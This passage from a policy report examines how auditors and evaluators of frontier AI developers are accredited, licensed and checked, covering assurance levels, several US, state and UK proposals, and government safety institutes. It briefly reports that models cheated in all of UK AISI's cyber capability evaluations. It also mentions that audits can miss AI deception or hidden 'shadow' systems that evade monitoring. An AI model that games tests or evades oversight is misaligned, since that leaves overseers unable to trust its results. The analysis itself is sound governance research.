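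### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a third party verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep access to information that the developer does not publish. Testing only the public version of a chatbot is therefore not an audit in this sense, however good the tests are.

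Audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They would assess the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the company. For example, an auditor might correctly report that a public chatbot is well controlled, while the developer's staff use an unreleased model with far broader permissions, or the developer might relax a filter a week after the audit ends.

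Some audits would be more thorough than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, so that readers know how far they can rely on a conclusion:

| Level | Time | Main access | What the audit can miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take sophisticated methods to draw out; gaps between written policy and practice | Now |
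| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; inspections at short notice | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

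The dates are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They think one of the first AAL-1 audits was a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

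The levels are useful because they require an auditor to disclose what it did not look for, but they describe its access and effort, not its skill. With three weeks of access, the pathogen laboratory could carry out an AAL-1 audit, ask each question once as before, and truthfully report that it had found little evidence of danger. It could even blame what it missed on the limits of AAL-1, although rephrasing a question is a simple method. Brundage and colleagues separately expect auditors to use methods that bring out a model's true capabilities, but someone has to check that they did. Even AAL-3 depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

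### Accreditation, inspection and repeated audits

Brundage and colleagues propose starting with an accreditation programme. Its basic tier would cover knowledge of AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity. Organisations could qualify through their accredited staff and their quality management systems. People without accreditation could still help with technical analysis.

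The auditors would answer to a nonprofit oversight body modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. A government would approve the body's standards. The body would inspect audits, investigate failures, fine auditors and revoke accreditation. For AAL-3 audits, it would receive the full, unredacted report. Its board would need many members from outside the AI and auditing industries, to make it harder for either industry to capture the body.

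Two of the suggested measures of audit quality bear on accuracy. *Inter-rater reliability* is the extent to which different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. *Re-performance* is the repetition of an audit by a separate auditor with equivalent access. Brundage and colleagues mention both only briefly, as examples of what watchdogs and policy researchers should look into.

Neither measure would expose a faulty method that both auditors share. If the second auditor uses a different method, however, re-performance could work fairly well for dangerous capabilities. It may be hard to say which of two accountants is right about the value of a company's assets. But if a second laboratory gets dangerous instructions out of a model that the first laboratory called safe, a biologist can read them and confirm that they would work. The first audit therefore missed at least what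 the second one found.

Repeating one in five AAL-1 audits at full price would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost of an audit, which is not prohibitive. The practical difficulty is that the developer would have to keep the same version of the model and let a second team examine it.

The plans for AAL-3 and AAL-4 include something closer to a test with planted faults. As a research priority, Brundage and colleagues want independent teams to try to forge the records auditors rely on, evade the monitoring, or create hidden "shadow" systems. This is meant to test the monitoring technology, but it would also be a blind test of the auditors if they did not know when a shadow system would appear.

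### Who pays the auditors, and who is qualified?

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would ban payment that depends on an audit's result, and they want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. That limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor with five equally large clients would get 20 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors may need to take on other kinds of work.

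Changing who pays would address the problem more directly. Insurers could pay, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk, or a regulator could pay auditors from a common fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well such arrangements work and did not choose one, but they wanted progress by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, they require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. Whoever pays, evaluators who now depend on a developer's goodwill may still feel pressure because they fear losing access to its next model.

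Auditors are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, has about 15 to 20. Many other experts own shares in AI companies. Under the proposal, a lead auditor could not own shares in the company being audited, and other team members would have to disclose theirs. Graduate students and other academics could fill some of the gaps after extra training.

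The shortage of auditors affects checks on auditors as much as the audits themselves. Anyone skilled enough to repeat a biosecurity audit, or to build a model with a hidden fault, could also be doing first audits. While developers are waiting for auditors, it will be tempting to treat second audits as optional.

### What developers want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a narrower role for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out its members' practices. Assessors can confirm a developer's own evaluation by rerunning tests, reviewing the methods, or checking whether the safety argument follows from the evidence. They can also test the model with their own methods, including attempts to get round the safeguards, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

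The developer decides when to involve an assessor and how deeply. The Forum wants assessors to get only the minimum information necessary, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors at the higher levels to be able to investigate a problem wherever it leads. Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a thief who could not break into the developer's systems might be able to break into a small laboratory's. But an assessor who sees only what the developer thinks necessary will struggle to notice that something is missing.

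The Forum says that assessors' methods vary in quality, that the results of attacks on safeguards depend on the tester's skill, and that even expert teams might miss new ways to get past safeguards. It recommends that developers select assessors carefully, but it doesn't propose testing the assessors. It describes accreditation standards as being at an early stage.

Yet its account of replication is a good argument for rerunning assessors' tests as well. Rerunning a developer's tests often reveals mistakes in how the developer ran them, or shows that small changes in a question's wording alter the result. An assessor's tests can have the same faults.

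### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, would give private organisations more power than an auditor has. They proposed *regulatory markets* in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and returned to the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The market would work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes that it wants. An outcome can be a number, such as a minimum level of consumers' access to credit, or a principle, such as keeping public confidence in road safety.
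2. It licenses several private regulators in each field, which may be companies or nonprofits.
3. Each AI company buys the services of one of these regulators.
4. The private regulator turns the government's outcomes into technical requirements and makes sure that its clients follow them.
5. The government checks whether the private regulator is achieving the outcomes, and can take away its licence if not.

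Hadfield and Clark argue that private regulators would all have to achieve the required outcomes to keep their licences, so they would compete on things such as finding a cheaper way to achieve the same result, rather than on how well they protect the public. This is their response to the objection that companies will buy from the most lenient regulator. It works only if the government has enough expertise to judge the outcomes and private regulators believe they could lose their licences.

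This is the only design here that would judge assessors mainly by results, which is a considerable attraction. It suits harms that happen often, such as road accidents, which a government can count to compare the clients of two private regulators after a year. The worst harms from frontier AI would probably be rare. Suppose that a lenient regulator's clients have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a strict regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance. After three years, the lenient regulator would have about an 86 per cent chance of a clean record, compared with 97 per cent for the strict one. The government could therefore learn very little from a clean record about which kind of regulator it had licensed.

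The government could choose an outcome it can measure sooner, such as how often a model gives useful help to someone who keeps asking about pathogens. If government testers got far more help from a model than the private regulator had reported, the regulator's licence should be in doubt. But the government would need skilled testers of its own. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough of them, which is one reason they favour relying mainly on private auditors.

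The market might also be small. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market for AI, raises the questions of whether start-ups could survive as private regulators, whether AI companies would buy them, and whether established firms would take most of the business. If only two private regulators remained, revoking one's licence would leave every company with a single supplier. The government might hesitate to revoke it, much as a notifying authority might hesitate to withdraw a notified body's designation when there are few others.

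### Independent verification organisations

A related idea has had more success with legislators. Fathom, a US nonprofit, promotes *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which it describes as expert-led bodies that verify whether AI systems meet safety standards (Fathom, 2026). Bills in several states would have a public authority license or designate IVOs.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls for accreditation of firms and individuals, rules on independence, standards of practice and clear liability. The essay quotes several people who run or work for assurance companies. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell which firms can do the work. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN thinks someone outside the commercial relationship must confirm an assessor's independence.

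Fathom also admits that existing credentials often prove very little. A new credential could easily have the same problem if it showed only that its holder had taken a course and had no conflicts of interest. The essay does not propose testing evaluators on systems with known problems.

Fathom gives one reason why proficiency tests for evaluators are difficult. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that she has to help clients define what "good" means in every project. If each client and evaluator agree on their own criteria, the organiser of a proficiency test has no accepted answer to score evaluators against. Fathom wants minimum technical criteria and shared benchmarks for particular fields, such as healthcare. With these, two firms could at least examine the same system and compare their results.

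### California's SB 813

California's SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, at first offered developers a great deal of legal protection but ended up offering very little. The March 2025 version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given a developer civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model that a private body had certified. The state's Attorney General would have designated these bodies, for three years at a time according to the Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*. By May, the bill offered a weaker protection, a *rebuttable presumption* that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

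Suppose criminals used a certified model to attack a hospital's computers, and the hospital sued the developer. Immunity would have defeated the claim however careless the developer had been. Under the presumption, the court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the hospital proved otherwise. Under the law California finally adopted, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

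The change also affects checks on auditors, because a lawsuit is one of the few ways an outsider could discover that an auditor had overlooked something. Immunity would have blocked many of these lawsuits and given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

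Later versions changed who would approve the assessors. One analysis from the California Legislature describes a new state commission that would designate IVOs, and a version before the California Assembly also included audits against an "advanced safety standard". The legislature removed the commission and the plans for state safety standards on 24 August 2026. The governor signed the bill on 9 September, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

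No developer has to use an IVO. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating them. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

- assesses the risks of AI systems and identifies the measures and methods behind its assessments
- has staff with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
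- is independent of the companies it assesses and free from their control.

Applicants must also describe the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Like other auditors, the IVO would still hope for repeat business.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take account of failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. The law sets no expiry date for a designation and does not require anyone to watch an IVO at work or review its files.

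Each year, an IVO must report on its standards and methods, changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence, and changes to the information in its application. It does not have to include in this report how often it was wrong, or any mistake it has since discovered, such as judging a dangerous model safe.

Still, the law does not stop the agency from asking applicants to pass a proficiency test as evidence of competence, or from treating repeated failures as a reason to doubt the competence of an IVO it has already designated. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and these would be a good place to propose a test.

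### Objections to fixing standards too early

The Business Software Alliance (2026), an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed SB 813 even after the August amendments. It argued that auditing methods are still developing and depend on the system and the risk, so a state scheme could favour particular methods too soon. It also complained that the bill set few minimum qualifications and did not require applicants to show a record of similar work, hold a recognised accreditation, or prove that anyone had independently validated their methods.

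Both complaints are reasonable, but they are hard to satisfy together. If the state demands accreditation and validated methods now, it will probably favour existing methods. Brundage and colleagues face the same dilemma, since rigid standards may turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let developers shop for a favourable opinion. They would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change.

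A performance test could ease this conflict. The state could give applicants a model with a hidden fault and let them look for it however they liked, so it would not have to decide whether red-teaming (simulated attacks) is better than a benchmark. The test items would need regular updating, but this would not require changing the law.

The Business Software Alliance would prefer companies to run their own risk management programmes and assess the impact of high-risk AI themselves. This would avoid the problem of incompetent auditors because no outside auditors would be involved. The Alliance also worries that audits will become compulsory in practice, because companies will want one to show a court. If it is right, the quality of IVOs will matter much more than it would if audits were voluntary in practice.

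### California's registry and the other states

California's governor signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that the Government Operations Agency must create a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may offer, sell or carry out the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. Auditors must supply information about themselves and follow rules on independence and integrity, but CalMatters' summary mentions no requirement to show that they are skilled at finding faults.

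The independence rules also seem to have weakened. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that the two laws are a first step towards audit requirements, and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If she is right, California is compiling its list of auditors before deciding what they must audit.

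Other states have gone less far:

- **Virginia.** An early version of HB 797, summarised in LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), would have had a state agency license IVOs, with an advisory board to help it license and audit them. The act that the governor signed in April 2026 only orders a study. The Virginia General Assembly asked its technology commission to consider whether licensing would be feasible and to report by 1 November 2026.
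- **Connecticut.** The General Assembly passed HB 5222, which includes a voluntary pilot programme. According to Fathom, IVOs would assess whether AI products meet safety standards set by the state.
- **Ohio.** HB 628 would create a voluntary framework for IVOs. It was before a House committee in March 2026, when a Fathom director spoke in favour of it, as reported in Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026).

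Under the early version of Virginia's proposal, the state was expected to audit IVOs after licensing them, but this provision was later dropped.

### Which of the five checks does each design contain?

| Design | Entry check | Periodic review | Witnessing or file review | Declared proficiency test | Blind proficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Accreditation | By the oversight body | Inspection of audits | No, though a second auditor might repeat an audit | No |
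| Frontier Model Forum | Selection by the developer | No | No | No | No |
| Regulatory markets | Government licence | Continuing proof of outcomes | Left to the government | No | No |
| Fathom's essay | Accreditation | Left to the accreditor | Left to the accreditor | No | No |
| SB 813 | State designation | Annual report, but no duty to reassess | Not required | No, but the agency could add one | No |
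| AB 1405 | Registration | Investigation of alleged violations | Possible during an investigation | No | No |

Repeating an audit compares two auditors. It would become a proficiency test if the oversight body decided in advance how to score them, and a blind one if the first auditor also did not know which of its audits another auditor would repeat. Outcomes in a regulatory market measure a private regulator's performance, but they fit none of the five checks. Unless the government tests the models itself, it may learn that a private regulator was careless only after someone has been harmed.

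## What do laws and bills outside the EU say about who may audit a frontier developer?

Outside the EU, the most detailed rules on who may audit a frontier developer are in a US bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would make the largest developers hire evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department, and an evaluator could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unsafe. It would not require anyone to test evaluators on a model with known faults. Congress has not passed this bill or its two main rivals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. California and New York have laws on frontier developers, but these let developers choose their own outside evaluators. The UK government plans to start by certifying individual professionals.

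### Two kinds of auditor in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revised bill still relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), the kind of private body that California's SB 813 recognises. The original text sets out the rules for these evaluators at length (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), though the revision may have changed some of them.

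The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The July text creates two separate duties, depending on the developer's size.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must commission a *compliance audit* every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety framework. No public authority licenses or approves this auditor. It must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.

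A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period must also hire a licensed IVO. The IVO has the harder task of deciding whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards are adequate. It also covers models the developer uses only internally, and it must report to the government at least every six months.

This second duty does not start until a year after the government first licenses an IVO that can take on a client. As in the EU, a shortage of evaluators would delay the requirement to use one.

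### Getting a licence

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license IVOs and write the detailed regulations. The applicant must submit a plan that includes:

- the benchmarks, technologies and methods it will use
- how it will prescribe corrective action and check that the developer carries it out
- how it will keep its methods up to date
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the assessing.

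Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on these decisions.

This entry check is demanding because it covers the applicant's methods as well as its staff and ownership. Suppose the pathogen laboratory applies with a plan to ask 400 questions once each. A panel of biologists and people skilled at getting round safeguards might well reject the plan, since real users rephrase their questions. But the panel would be judging a written plan, and the July text doesn't require a trial run, so a laboratory could promise persistent questioning and still do it badly.

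Under the bill's unusual definition of acceptable mitigation, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that one incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Two honest IVOs could agree on everything a model can do but disagree about whether it passes, because one expects greater benefits from it. Testing IVOs on known answers would therefore work better for their findings about what a model can do than for their final verdicts.

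The July text gives a licence no expiry date and requires no renewal. The Under Secretary could add both by regulation.

### Losing a licence

The regulations must list the findings that require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence. These include a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, a loss of independence, and methods that new technology has made obsolete. SB 813 has no equivalent rule on obsolete methods.

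The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if models that the IVO verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO shows that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models failed because the developer did not make them. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, praised the bill for letting the government revoke a licence "when a verifier's work does not hold up in the field".

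A strength of this rule is that it judges an evaluator by whether it was right, which few other proposals do, but it may be too blunt to work well. Read literally, it would revoke an IVO's licence for missing a single danger that no competent evaluator could have foreseen. Officials would also be reluctant to use the rule if IVOs were scarce, as with notified bodies. IVOs would have a reason to list every conceivable weakness in every report so that they could later point to the right one, and a developer that received 200 recommendations would struggle to tell which ones mattered.

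The rule also depends on somebody discovering the failure. The July text has two provisions that could help.

The IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days if new information leads it to determine that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. This would reveal many changes, but an IVO that reported a mistake in its own method would be providing evidence against itself. Not reporting the mistake would also be a ground for revocation if someone discovered the omission.

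The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, including to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". This is the closest any of the three bills comes to a check on accuracy. A second IVO with a better method could reveal that the pathogen laboratory's report was badly wrong. But the bill does not require a second IVO or set a minimum number of these checks. The government could ask the laboratory to repeat its own work, which would probably reproduce the mistake. If the Under Secretary used the power only after an incident, it would do little to find careless IVOs whose mistakes had not led to one.

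The government can read an IVO's full report and supporting materials on request, and the IVO must keep them for five years. An official could use them for a thorough file review, though the bill does not require one.

### Immunity for licensed evaluators

The July text would protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Suppose an IVO had assessed a model that criminals later used to attack several hospitals, killing 60 patients. The families could sue the IVO only for wilful misconduct, not carelessness, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. Even that claim would fail if the IVO had acted consistently with its obligations and the regulations.

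Some protection from lawsuits makes sense, because a nonprofit with 30 staff could not insure itself against billions of dollars in damages, and without protection there might be no applicants. But with few lawsuits to expose an evaluator's mistakes, more would depend on the Under Secretary. The fines in the bill's section on IVOs apply to developers, so revocation would be the main penalty for an IVO that does poor work.

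Congress would also get little information about IVOs' accuracy. Under the July text, its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on the market for IVOs. The report would have to cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, and how independent they are of the AI industry, but not how often they are right.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers, welcomed the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but wanted further improvements to the text.

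### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would use IVOs for the evaluations. Their comparison of the bills does not cover how MONITOR's evaluators would qualify or lose their status.

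If approval depends on the evaluator's report, those terms would matter even more than they do in the FRONTIER Act. Like a notified body's client, a developer would challenge a wrong refusal but not a wrong approval, so the government would need to recheck some of the models that passed.

The SAFE AI Act would use government staff instead. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that were unacceptably dangerous. Most of these measures would take 18 months to start.

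This largely removes the question of who licenses the evaluator, along with the commercial relationship that might make it lenient, but it leaves open whether the evaluations are accurate. A government evaluator can also ask each question only once, and it would have no licence for an outside authority to withdraw. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", but the release mentions no qualifications for the evaluators and no test of their work. A long stay inside one company could also make an evaluator sympathetic to its staff, so the government might want to rotate evaluators between companies.

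### Auditors by the end of December

Some developers are due to hire auditors before Congress decides who may audit them. On 3 December 2026, the chairs of the Trump administration's AI task force and leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for a nonbinding accord. The companies have until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes the news site Semafor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) names the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

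This gives them about 19 working days, slightly fewer than the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests for a public call for evaluators. The companies would also choose their auditors before they had settled the control standards. Neither report mentions qualifications for the auditors or a public body to approve them. A company that already works with a good evaluator could easily meet the deadline, but one that starts looking in December may have to take whoever is free.

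### State laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Developers with a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that includes their approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When they release a new frontier model, they must also report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

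SB 53 does not require an audit, and it sets no qualifications for these third parties. A developer could satisfy the disclosure rule by truthfully reporting that a university group tested its model for two days. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. In October 2026, after SB 813 had created only a voluntary scheme, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) still described mandatory audits as something California wants.

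New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, so it too relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers but does not create a licence for their auditors. The department already supervises banks and insurers, and that experience would be useful if New York ever added an auditor licence.

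IAPP's *A view from DC* compares three state frameworks for frontier developers and finds that they share transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but it does not list evaluator qualifications among the shared features. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups with SB 53 and the RAISE Act, is the most likely to set them. It may require outside audits of large developers, and anyone who relies on such an audit should check how the final text defines a competent auditor.

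None of the three current federal bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, so a state could probably still require its auditors to pass a proficiency test. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had warned that an earlier federal draft might override the state laws on frontier developers.

### What "independent" and "competent" leave open

The July FRONTIER text sets two standards of independence. A compliance auditor and its client must have no financial interest in each other. This clearly covers shares, but it is less clear whether it covers a consultancy contract worth half the auditor's income, or free computing time from the developer. An IVO must be independent of the whole AI industry, a much stricter standard that could exclude good evaluators who gained their experience working for developers. The Under Secretary would have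 to decide whether, say, an engineer who left OpenAI two years ago is independent enough.

The July text explicitly bans paying compliance auditors by result, but leaves IVOs' fees to the regulations on conflicts of interest. This may be an oversight, since IVOs would have the more important job.

An accounting firm could argue that it has "demonstrated competence" because it has two safety researchers on contract, even if it has never proved that it gets the right answers. The bill does not specify who must be satisfied by the demonstration, so in practice the developer would decide. A regulator could make the requirement much stricter by accepting only good results on models with known faults as a demonstration.

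Legislators may have kept these words vague because they had few precise alternatives. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for a federal framework and found that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. That is a good reason not to prescribe a method in law, but a law could require a test on known faults without prescribing one.

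The US texts compare as follows on the five checks:

| Text | Entry check | Periodic review | Witnessing or file review | Declared proficiency test | Blind proficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, compliance audit (July text) | By the developer | None | Government can read a redacted report | No | No |
| FRONTIER, licensed IVO (July text) | Federal licence | No fixed interval, but a list of grounds for revocation | Government can demand the full file | No, but it can order a repeat assessment | No |
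| MONITOR | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | None known | None known |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Government chooses its staff | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | None known | None known |
| White House accord | By the developer | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| SB 53 and RAISE | By the developer, if it uses an evaluator | None | None | No | No |

### The UK plans to certify people first

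No UK law requires audits of frontier developers. In September 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a plan for the whole AI testing and auditing market. The department put the number of firms at 524. It worried that customers could not easily tell which firms did good work, and it considered three remedies.

The first option was to certify or register professionals, as happens with accountants. The second was to certify the process an evaluator uses, and the third was to accredit firms, probably through UKAS. The department chose to start with professionals, mainly because the other two options depend on agreed standards for assessing AI, which were not mature enough.

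If the government had certified the pathogen laboratory's process too early, it might have approved the rule of asking each question once, which would have given the laboratory a reason to keep it. An accreditation body without a good standard would have checked mostly whether the staff followed the manual, while a certified professional might have known that the manual was wrong.

But even an excellent tester will miss things if her firm allows two days for the job or wants to keep the client happy. Accrediting the firm addresses some of these pressures, so stopping at the first step would be risky. Shea Brown of BABL AI, however, told Fathom that accreditation should come first.

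The department planned to form a consortium to lay the groundwork for certification. The consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills and competences framework, and guidance on the information evaluators need from the companies they assess. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Fifteen months later, no national certification scheme for AI evaluators appears to have opened.

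The roadmap provides for an entry check and leaves later checks to the future scheme. It does not require candidates to find known faults in an AI system. Of the three options, certifying professionals is probably the easiest to combine with such a test, because professions already set practical exams. An examiner could give 50 candidates the same model with the same hidden fault, which would cost much less than arranging 50 full audits and would show which faults are hard to find. The scheme would need to repeat the exam every year or two to keep up with new models.

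## What do government safety institutes test, and who checks them?

Government safety institutes test frontier models for dangerous abilities, often before release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run these tests under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither accredits private evaluators, and nobody appears to check regularly whether the institutes' own findings are correct. The institutes have compared methods with their counterparts abroad, which is the closest thing frontier AI has to an interlaboratory comparison. When a UK test went wrong in July 2026, UK AISI investigated itself and announced an outside review, but that review does not appear to have been published by early December.

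### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the institute in November 2023 as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not as a regulator. Its job, according to its founding document, is to build evidence about the risks of advanced AI and to supply technical tools for governance and regulation.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access. UK AISI relies instead on voluntary arrangements, and has announced partnerships or collaborations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers sometimes let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so it can measure what the underlying model can do.

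The institute's access to new models proved fragile in September 2026. Jones's *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it for UK testing, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US agencies had finished their own reviews. It wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

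An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its models has some reason to avoid displeasing that developer. The developer doesn't pay the institute, as it would a private evaluator, but it could decline to share its next model if it disliked the findings.

UK AISI's publications in 2026 included test results for named models, such as the cyberattack abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and studies of weaknesses in its own kind of testing. One study found that models cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Another found that evaluators measure different abilities when they let an agent use more computing power. An evaluator that stops too early repeats the pathogen laboratory's mistake, because it will report that a model can do less than it really can.

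UK AISI's findings aren't binding, and it can't block a release or order a developer to fix a fault. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute offers to help industry develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

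CAISI's access also comes from agreements. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release evaluations and related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) adds that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified environments. Testers can then use secret knowledge, such as knowledge about weapons, but most outside scientists cannot check the work.

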